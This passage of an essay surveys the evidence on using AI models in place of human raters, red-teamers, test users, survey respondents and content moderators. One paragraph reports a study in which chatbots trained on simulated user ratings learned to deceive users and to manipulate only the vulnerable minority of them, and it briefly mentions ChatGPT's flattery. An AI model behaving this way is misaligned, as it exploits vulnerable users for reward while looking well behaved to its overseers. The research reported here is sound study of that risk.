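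People disagree about many texts, so the fair test of a model judge is whether it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, ran this test on 14 tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a text contains negative campaigning. The three researchers, all PhD students, each labeled 100 texts per task. So did 13 models, which followed the same written instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α:

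α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters when a category is rare. On one task, the three coders agreed about 90% of the time, but α was only 0.37, because people who nearly always answer "no" will agree on most texts by chance.

On the seven tasks where the coders agreed best, their average α was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the coders averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also did worse on texts that people found hard. On the easier tasks, the models matched one coder about 89% of the time when the other two agreed about a text, and 66% when they disagreed.

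Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who agreed with the coders considerably less than the models did. This matters because developers would often be using models to replace crowdworkers. When the researchers improved the instructions for one task, agreement among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that. Two of the weaker models got worse, perhaps because the new instructions were more complicated.

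The human standard here was fairly low, since the coders had no training or practice, and a trained team would probably agree more. The tasks also involved deciding whether a text fits a definition, while many RLHF annotators have to say which of two answers they like better. A model can't work out the right choice from written rules in that case.

In a smaller test for *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators checked whether chatbot answers broke the rules in a list of undesirable behaviors. A model judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. With only 90 comparisons between people, that two-point gap could easily be chance.

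A judge can have serious weaknesses even when its agreement scores are similar to those of human experts. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge to classify what chatbots do when a user disagrees with them, which could help a developer detect flattery. For one question, the judge chose among four categories to describe what happened to the chatbot's original claim. After correcting for chance, it agreed with a human expert about as well as two experts agreed with each other (0.52 and 0.54). But when both experts chose the same category, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. It reached 85.2% when it only had to decide whether the chatbot had kept or dropped its claim.

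*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) gives a more technical example. Judges scored how likely it was that two database entries described the same thing. Human annotators gave matching pairs about 9.8 points on average and the other pairs about 1.9. The best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with theirs. But when the prompt revealed which pairs matched, the correlations for matching pairs alone were between 0.23 and 0.41, depending on the judge. A judge that merely tells the two groups apart will get a high overall correlation, because the groups' scores are so different. (People gave nearly all matching pairs top marks, which leaves little variation to predict and may explain part of the drop.)

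Model judges also tend to prefer answers written in their own style. Nakamura and colleagues' test couldn't detect this bias because the models sorted political texts and never compared their own writing with someone else's. The bias is most dangerous in RLAIF, where a model may judge answers from a closely related model. If it gives higher scores to answers that share its habits, training will strengthen those habits, and the scores will rise whether or not the answers have improved. Using a judge from another developer reduces the problem, but many models have learned from similar data and may favor the same style.

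### Automated red-teaming

In automated red-teaming, one model writes messages meant to make another misbehave, a judge scores the replies, and the attacking model uses the scores to decide what to try next. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) attributes the appeal of automation to the drawbacks of human red-teaming, which takes skilled people and a lot of time, and can be inconsistent or overlook whole lines of attack.

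Automation clearly works well on some problems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) studied people trying to solve AI security challenges. Those who relied entirely on automation succeeded 76.9% of the time and those who combined it with manual work succeeded 63.1% of the time, both higher rates than for people who worked only by hand. Even some techniques that seem to need human creativity succeeded 37.1 percentage points more often when automated. People chose their own methods, though, so some of this advantage may be due to skilled people being more likely to automate.

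A security challenge also has a definite solution, so software can tell when an attack has worked. Software has much more trouble recognizing an answer that would humiliate someone. Researchers interviewed 15 red-teamers for *Organization Matters* (2025). Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. One said that harmful content often needs "human thinking to detect". The tools have improved since, so fewer red-teamers might say this now.

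Human teams are most likely to find faults that automated tools miss when spotting them requires knowing how particular people live and what hurts them. The Korean participants in Kim and colleagues' study got chatbots to express a prejudice against graduates of universities outside Seoul. An attacking model could have done the same only if someone had thought to give it that target, and its judge would have needed to recognize the subtler insults. Human teams can miss such faults too. The red-teamers in *Organization Matters* rarely drew on research about users, although one described a team that included some real users.

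There are few good measurements of what people find and automation misses. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that the field has no standard definition of success, and argues that automation should support people's judgment instead of replacing it. A useful experiment would give a human team and an automated system the same model and the same budget, then count the types of fault that only one of them found. Counting successful attacks would be less informative because a program can find the same fault many times.

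Automation still leaves people with work. Suppose an automated system makes 10,000 attempts and 1% produce a harmful answer. If its automated judge is right 95% of the time on both harmful and harmless answers, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 harmless ones. Someone then has to read 590 answers to find the 95 real faults, and nobody sees the five the judge missed. That is far less work than reading all 10,000, but if the five missed answers all concern the same group of people, the developer won't know it has a problem.

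### Simulated users

Developers use simulated users to test AI agents, such as one that handles returns for an online shop. They give a model a goal and some background, for example that it is a customer who wants to exchange a pair of shoes but has lost the order number. The model then talks to the agent, and software checks whether the agent made the right change to the shop's records. Developers can run thousands of these conversations overnight.

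*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of AI agents. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote in much the same style as one another, and lacked realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did when rating the agents on eight aspects of quality.

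The size of the error varies, so a developer can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. This may be because simulated users are cooperative, which makes ordinary tasks easier, while real people are better at noticing when an agent is confused on a hard task and helping it.

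Seshadri and colleagues found that changing only the simulator changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points, so two companies could report 60% and 69% for the same agent. They also found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so an agent could pass its tests and still fail many of these customers.

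*MirrorBench* (2026) lists other common faults. Simulated users write too much, lose track of what they wanted, and drift out of their role. Some of this is probably because developers train chatbots to be patient, clear and helpful, and then ask the same models to play people who may be none of these things.

Simulated users are more convincing when researchers want to know whether something can go wrong at all. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained chatbots with reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users, much as a company might train on thumbs-up clicks. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly.

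A calculation with invented numbers shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose every user rates an honest answer 0.6, while vulnerable users rate a manipulative answer 0.9 and other users rate it 0.2.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Answers everyone honestly | 0.600 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.214 |
| Manipulates only vulnerable users | 0.606 |

If the chatbot can tell who is vulnerable, it gets the highest rating by manipulating only those users. The gain is tiny, but the ratings don't penalize it. In a test on average users, the chatbot would appear well behaved. Williams and Carroll considered further safety training and a model judge to filter out bad answers, but neither reliably solved the problem.

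Their experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, and the researchers found this out without putting vulnerable people at risk. It doesn't show how many real users a chatbot would manipulate, because real people may be harder to fool or less likely to reward it. ChatGPT's trouble with flattery the following spring made the basic concern about such training look reasonable, though OpenAI hasn't reported that its model targeted particular users.

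### Simulated survey respondents

A pollster who wants to save money can give a model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old Black woman in Ohio who votes Democratic, and ask how she would answer a question. Repeating this with a thousand descriptions produces a synthetic survey.

Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the Pew Research Center tested surveys of simulated people and found that these surveys were poor at estimating public opinion and especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), another part of the study, found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look almost universal.

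The polling firm Verasight got similar results, though it sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this conclusion. In its paper *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the synthetic figure for approval of Donald Trump was off by only about four points, but the average error was roughly 15 points for Hispanic and Black respondents and reached 30 for small subgroups. Its *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts for 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for averages of ordinary polls.

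*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) is more favorable to simulation. Its system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. It did less well on the size of the differences. On questions the system had not seen, about 4.5% of a group's predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real ones, compared with about 5.6% when each group was assumed to answer like the country as a whole. The system therefore removed only about a fifth of the error.

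### Agents built from interviews

Models do better when given more information about each person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer asked each person about their life and opinions for about two hours. Participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

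In the latest version of the study, from November 2026, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 information about one person at a time and asked it to answer as that person would. The information excluded the questions the model had to predict. The table shows how often each method matched the person's answers on the General Social Survey.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
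| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants' answers | 72.6% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller language model trained on participants' interviews and answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given only demographics, a leading model predicted people's answers barely better than assuming everybody would give the same answer. Given the interview and survey answers, it did about 92% as well as people did at repeating their own answers. That is a big improvement, but an older statistical method without a language model did just as well when it could learn from other participants' answers to the same question. The language model's advantage is that it doesn't need those answers, so researchers can ask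 it new questions.

The extra information did not help with the economic games, in which people decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. The simulations predicted people's real choices no better than guessing the average choice for everyone. They stayed too rational, with choices too close to those that earn the most money. People's accounts of themselves may not reveal what they do when money is at stake.

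Simulations also exaggerated the results of experiments. With demographics only, the typical effect was 8.2 times as large as in real people, and with the full information it was still 4.9 times as large. A researcher who used the simulation to plan an experiment could therefore recruit far too few people. She would need about 390 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect (0.2 standard deviations). If she planned around a simulated effect 4.9 times as large, she would recruit about 17 per group.

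Still, the simulations predicted well which of the five experiments would have larger effects, with a correlation of 0.92. Five experiments are too few to rely on, but simulations like these could help a team decide which ideas to test on people first.

Park and colleagues found smaller differences in accuracy between groups than one might expect from the polling studies. When the model had only demographic information, its accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the political groups it predicted best and worst. With the full information, the gap was 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. The gap by race was at most 3.6 points for any type of simulation. But the study took place entirely in English, and only 2.3% of participants had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%.

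Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterward. Gallup is testing Simile's method independently to learn whether it can "deepen, not replace" Gallup's understanding of people. However, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which simulations of specific people, called "digital twins", did not yet reproduce the views of the people they were modeled on.

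Simulated respondents may already be taking surveys without the pollster's knowledge. The Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI accounts, each answering 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could earn $30,000 a month. A cheat would earn about $22 on Pew's own panel, whose members can't sign themselves up or answer surveys all day. When researchers compare a model with respondents from an open online platform, some of those respondents may also be models.

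### Why models flatten minority groups

Simulated respondents usually vary too little. In Park and colleagues' study, answers from simulations based on demographics had only 70% of the spread of real answers. These simulated people's opinions were also too consistent, so a simulated conservative was conservative about almost everything. When the simulations were given the full information, the spread rose to 87%.

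*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives two reasons why this happens and why it may be worse for minorities. Text on the internet rarely states who wrote it, and when a text does mention, say, blind people, the writer is often sighted. A model that plays a blind person may therefore repeat what sighted people think blind people are like. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to answer a question about immigration as a blind person, it said that it couldn't fully see the crowds at the border, as if blindness must shape a person's views on every subject.

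To test this, the researchers collected answers from 3,200 people with 16 identities. Some described their own group, while others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check whether answers from four 2023 models were closer to the self-descriptions or the imitations. On a question about what life is like for each group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people, and 23 for white people. White people rarely write about being white, so this problem isn't limited to minorities, but stereotypes probably do more harm to groups that have less chance to correct them.

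The second reason is that training makes unusual opinions disappear. Rewarding a model for producing likely text only partly explains this, because if 70% of a group supports a policy, a model trained only to predict text should express support 70% of the time. Later training, which teaches chatbots to give the answers that raters prefer, is probably a bigger cause. Wang and colleagues also suspect that this later training made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 especially uniform. In 100 answers to a question, these two models typically used only three of five possible positions.

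Simple fixes helped only partly. Giving the model a name common among Black Americans, instead of telling it to speak as a Black person, often made its answers more like those of real Black participants. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output turned it into gibberish before it became as varied as people's answers.

The researchers found no such misrepresentation when the models labeled text, for example by explaining whether a message was toxic, because a person's identity made little difference to the answers. This is encouraging for the use of models as raters, but the researchers tested toxicity with only three messages, so the result can't show that models will recognize every insult that a minority would.

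### How averages hide failures

The error in an overall result is the average of the errors for each group, weighted by the group's size:

overall error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here w is a group's share of the population and e is the error for that group, which can be positive or negative. A 15-point error for a group that makes up 12% of the population changes a synthetic survey's overall result by only 1.8 points, and an error in the other direction for another group can cancel that. Verasight's synthetic survey could therefore be only four points off overall while being badly wrong about Black and Hispanic respondents.

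The same thing can happen when a model judges safety. Suppose 2% of posts are in a dialect that the judge misreads half the time, and it gets 97% of the other posts right. Its overall accuracy is still about 96%, but a filter that relies on it may block harmless posts by people who write in that dialect or let through abuse aimed at them. People at risk from a chatbot are also often a small share of its users, and they may have written little of the text it was trained on.

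Developers can find such failures only by testing each group separately, which requires answers from real people. To estimate a group's opinion to within about five percentage points, a pollster needs answers from roughly 385 of its members. For 16 groups, that is more than 6,000 people if the groups don't overlap. A company that has surveyed them has less need to simulate their answers to those questions, though it might still use a simulation for new ones.

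### Which jobs can models take over?

The table assumes a recent, capable model and a developer that has checked it against people on the same kind of task.

| Job | Does the evidence support replacing people? |
|---|---|
| Applying a clear written rule to ordinary text | Yes, for most of the work |
| Making fine distinctions, or judging what hurts a particular group | No |
| Trying many variations of a known attack | Yes |
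| Discovering new kinds of harm | No |
| Finding obvious faults in an agent before people use it | Yes |
| Measuring how well an agent will serve real customers | No |
| Showing that a training method can lead to manipulation | Yes |
| Trying out survey questions or choosing which experiment to run first | Partly, as a first step before asking people |
| Estimating a minority's opinions or the size of an effect | No |

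The results of a check on one model may not hold for its successor, or even for a slightly different prompt. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found that ChatGPT's simulated answers changed with small differences in the prompt's wording, and changed over three months even when the wording stayed the same. Newer models aren't always better stand-ins. When Park and colleagues gave models only demographics, Claude Opus 5.5's answers lacked variety, a problem the older GPT-4o showed little of. A developer that replaces its raters or test users with a model therefore needs to keep some people available to check each new version.

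## When does replacing people with simulations protect them?

Even an imperfect simulation may be worth using if it spares someone from reading about torture all day. But protection is rarely the main reason people give for using one. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with models. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale, eight mentioned cost, eight mentioned more diverse data, and only six mentioned protecting participants.

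Those six have a good argument. If a model labels a violent passage, nobody has to read it, and a model doesn't need informed consent, counseling or enough savings to refuse the work. Researchers can also study situations too dangerous for real participants. One proposal is to use models to test what to say to a suicidal person, since a bad answer could lead to a participant's death. In another, Anthropic says its method reduces the need for people to do the "rather unsavory work" of tricking a model into writing harmful content.

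Agnew and colleagues think that models' technical faults, such as inventing facts, undermine the other three motives for replacing people with simulations, but not the motive of protecting them. That is true if protection covers only participants, who are safe whether or not the model is right. But a developer that wants to reduce harm overall also has to consider harm to the people who use its product.

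### Errors that reach users

Content moderation shows what can go wrong, because platforms have automated it on a large scale. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed about 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, 152.6 million of them automatically. It reinstated about 8.4 million after further review, or roughly one for every 21 removed. The figures don't show how many of these mistakes the software made, or how many wrongly removed videos stayed down.

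A fair comparison is between the software and the moderators it replaces, who also make mistakes. Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more real violations. But Meta employees told The Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision fixed (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

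Both accounts could be true. If posts in less common languages produce 10% of all mistakes, the total would still fall by 12.5% if mistakes doubled in those languages and fell by a quarter everywhere else. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that users in the Global South will suffer most from Meta's cuts, because past moderation failures there have let online abuse turn into persecution offline.

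A company that replaces people should therefore publish error rates for each language, next to the rates for the people it replaced. When a committee of British MPs asked TikTok how it would keep users safe with fewer moderators, the company replied that the changes would improve the "efficacy of moderation" but did not share its data or risk assessment, according to MLex's *UK committee accuses TikTok of secrecy about AI use in content moderation* (2025).

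Some of these errors matter more than others. TikTok can restore a video that it wrongly removed, while PTSD can last for years, so a few more wrong removals may be acceptable if they come with less harm to moderators. It is much harder to justify a filter error that lets a chatbot encourage a teenager's suicide.

### Who loses a say?

Agnew and colleagues' main objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate simulation. They argue that taking part in development gives people some power over it. Participants can withhold their data, opt out, complain or resist, and a model that replaces them does none of this on their behalf. Several proposals would simulate women or racial minorities to make data more diverse. Agnew and colleagues call this artificial inclusion, because the group appears in the dataset but has no influence on the product.

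They also point out that a model won't report unethical conduct to a regulator or a journalist. A model would have spared OpenAI's annotators in Nairobi the work, but it couldn't have told a reporter about it, and the public would probably know less about how OpenAI built its filter.

People can also benefit from the work. The Korean graduates who got chatbots to insult people like them found it distressing, but many said it gave them a sense of agency. Using simulated graduates instead would have prevented both the distress and the sense of agency.

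However, most paid feedback gives workers very little power. An annotator who follows long instructions from a client she can't identify, and who can lose her account without explanation, has hardly any say to lose. Agnew and colleagues themselves criticize projects that call people participants without giving them influence. They accept that some people may want to give up the role but think developers should ask them first. They also propose letting participants help set a project's goals and then monitor whether the models that replace them represent their views. Kenya's Data Labelers Association, for example, could tell developers which tasks its members most want automated.

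Developers also lose useful feedback when they stop dealing with annotators. The annotator at Sama who asked whether a story counted as sexual violence had found a gap in OpenAI's categories. A model might just have chosen a label. Agnew and colleagues argue that researchers interpret people's answers partly by imagining themselves in the same position, which they can't do reliably with a model. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) similarly argues that models can complement human participants but can't replace them.

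### Lost income

Replacing workers protects them from the material but also costs them their wages, as happened when Sama dropped its work for OpenAI. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use fewer moderators from outside companies such as Accenture (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). By June, AI did half of Meta's content review, and the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

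Some of these cuts protect nobody, because another person takes over the work. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers and that the platforms were moving part of the work elsewhere. TikTok put more than 400 London jobs at risk under a plan to concentrate moderation in fewer places (*TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation*, Nation.Cymru, 2025). If a moderator in London loses her job and someone in a cheaper city watches the same videos, that person is harmed instead.

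When a model actually takes over dangerous work, lost wages are a reason to compensate the workers rather than to keep exposing them to harm. Few people would keep an asbestos factory open to save jobs. Developers can usually afford the compensation. One proposal that Agnew and colleagues reviewed estimated that labels from a model cost about a thirtieth as much as labels from crowdworkers. At that rate, a model could do $100,000 worth of labeling for about $3,300, leaving about $96,700 that could go toward severance pay and continued therapy.

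Protecting people justifies automating only the work that harms them. A company that wants to save money will automate whatever is easiest, which may be the mild, clear-cut cases. Workers would then lose the pay from their safest work and be left with the work that makes them ill.

### Does automation reduce exposure or concentrate it?

Automation also depends on human work. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that contract and gig workers train the moderation systems built into chatbots. Even if a simulation needs no consent, it may depend on people who never consented, including those whose writing the model learned from.

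The case for replacement still holds, since a developer can use a set of labels many times. A few dozen people in Nairobi read passages so that a filter could check far more text than they could have read in a lifetime. But exposure continues after the first dataset because rules change, users find new ways to evade the filter, and someone has to check that it still works.

The moderators who remain may get the worst cases. Meta (2026) plans to give AI "repetitive reviews of graphic content" and leave people the most complex and consequential decisions, such as reports to the police. Handing over the repetitive reviews should help moderators. But reports to the police are likely to include child abuse and threats to kill, so a small group could be left with little else. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), former TikTok moderator Lynda Ouazar says that moderators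 deal with what gets past the software, including terrorism, rape and child sexual exploitation.

TikTok's figures suggest that its moderators' total exposure has fallen. Moderators seem to have removed about 22.7 million videos in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, TikTok removed more than 188 million videos and said that over 97% of the removals were automated, which leaves at most about 6 million removed by moderators. That would be a fall of roughly 75% in six months. But TikTok may not have counted the two figures in the same way, and they leave out videos that moderators watched and left up. They also don't show how much each remaining moderator sees.

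Suppose a company has 100 moderators who each see 100 severe items a day, or 10,000 in total. Software takes over half of the severe items and nearly all the mild ones, so the company keeps only 20 moderators. Total exposure to severe items falls by half, but each remaining moderator now sees 250 a day instead of 100, with fewer mild items in between. To prevent each person's exposure from rising, the company would have to keep at least 50 moderators and give them shorter shifts or other work.

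No company seems to have published the number of disturbing items per moderator before and after automation, although platforms should have these records. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* draws on the history of content moderation to warn that automation may have raised the pace expected of moderators without giving them more support. Software that wrongly flags harmless posts also creates more work for them. These concerns are reasonable, but they rest on interviews, surveys and history, not on measured exposure. The evidence so far is consistent with both a large reduction in total exposure and a worse job for the moderators who remain.

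### Using fewer people without trusting the model

In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, Heer (2026) quotes the journalist Charles Arthur on the dilemma that moderating content traumatizes people, but giving the work to AI eliminates jobs and reduces accountability. When developers want to measure something, such as how often a chatbot writes graphic violence, they can use both by combining many labels from a model with a few from people.

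Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to do this. The model labels a very large number of items, N, and people label a small sample, n. The model also labels the items in the sample, so that the developer can see how far it differs from people. If f is the model's label and y is the human label, then

estimate = average of f over the N items + average of (y − f) over the n items

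The second term corrects the model's bias. If the model finds violence too rarely, people will find more of it in the sample, and the correction raises the estimate. The uncertainty is roughly

variance ≈ Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

The first part almost disappears when N is very large. The second part is small if the model and people usually agree, because most of the differences are then zero.

As an invented example, suppose about half of a chatbot's answers to a set of disturbing prompts contain graphic violence. A yes/no label that is "yes" half the time has a variance of 0.25. If people label 1,000 answers and the developer ignores the model, the variance of the estimated share is 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

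Suppose the model disagrees with people on 10% of answers, half in each direction. The difference y − f is then 1 for 5% of answers, −1 for another 5%, and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.10. With 400 human labels, the variance of the estimate is 0.10/400, which is also 0.00025. The developer gets the same precision while people read 600 fewer answers, a 60% reduction in exposure.

Suppose the model labels 52% of 100,000 answers as violent. Among the 400 answers that people also labeled, it flags 22 that people consider acceptable and misses 18 that they consider violent. The correction is (18 − 22)/400, or −1 percentage point, so the combined estimate is 51%.

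If disagreement rises to 25%, the variance of the difference is 0.25, the same as for the human labels alone, so the method no longer reduces the number of human labels needed. Above 25%, it needs more human labels than an estimate that doesn't use the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a tuned version that avoids this problem by multiplying the model's labels by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the plain estimate, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. In this example, the best weight is 0.8 at 10% disagreement and 0.5 at 25%. The table shows how many human labels each version needs to match the precision of 1,000 human labels alone.

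| Disagreement between model and people | Plain estimate | Tuned estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 190 |
| 10% | 400 | 360 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 750 |
| 40% | 1,600 | 960 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the tuned version. The number of human labels needed falls by about R², the share of the variation in people's labels that the model's labels explain. At 10% disagreement, R² is 0.64, so people need to label about 64% fewer answers.

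The answers that people check have to be chosen at random. If people check only the answers the model was unsure about, they will miss its confident mistakes, and the correction will be wrong. The same problem arises if a vendor tries to protect people by sending them only the mildest answers. A developer can sample some types of answer more often than others, which helps when violence is rare, but it has to know each answer's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. A random sample may also be easier on annotators than a queue of the worst cases, because it includes harmless answers.

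The method estimates an average and doesn't correct individual labels, so a filter that relies on the model will still make the same mistakes. Each small group also needs its own random sample, and people have to label new samples from time to time. Agnew and colleagues note that a model trained before 2018 would not have predicted how social media users' privacy concerns changed after March of that year.

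A red-teamer who knows how a group gets insulted could write ten prompts and use software to produce hundreds of variations. She would have to imagine fewer abusive scenarios, though someone would still need to check a sample of the model's replies.

### How to decide

A developer can start by considering how disturbing the material is. If the task is harmless, replacing people doesn't protect them, and the developer should admit that it is deciding based on cost and quality. If the material could make people ill, the developer should use a model for as much of the work as it can.

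How much of the work a model should do also depends on how much harm a mistake would cause and to whom. When mistakes are minor and easy to reverse, a model can do most of the work while people check a random sample. When a mistake could get someone killed or arrested, a person should make the final decision, unless tests on each affected group show that the model does better than a person.

Some tasks also depend on lived experience, such as recognizing an insult that only one community would understand. For these, the developer should ask members of that community whether they want to take part, pay them, and let them influence what it tests.

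If the work still needs people, the developer has to check which safeguards are available before anyone starts. At a minimum, it should limit daily exposure, pay people for the time they worked if they stop early, and provide a therapist who doesn't report to their employer. Pendse and colleagues note that some moderators make images smaller, which costs nothing to allow. Few safeguards are well supported by evidence, so the developer should also measure how people are doing and stop the work if they get worse.

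| Task | Exposure | Cost of a mistake | Lived experience needed? | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking nouns and verbs | Harmless | Low | No | Whoever does it best for the price |
| Measuring how often a chatbot writes graphic violence | Severe | Moderate | No | A model, with a random human sample |
| Finding insults aimed at one group | Moderate to severe | High for that group | Yes | Paid volunteers from the group, helped by software |
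| Deciding whether to report suspected child abuse to the police | Severe | Very high | No | Trained employees with strict limits on exposure |
| Testing a chatbot's replies to suicidal users | Possibly fatal for participants | Very high | Yes | Simulated users first, then clinicians and recovered volunteers |

In the suicide example, simulated users can reveal obviously dangerous replies without putting anyone at risk. Good results would not show that the chatbot is safe, so clinicians and people who have recovered from a crisis would still need to read the conversations for replies that would have made things worse. If the developer can't find enough suitable people or support them properly, it should not release the feature and should have the chatbot direct suicidal users to human help instead.
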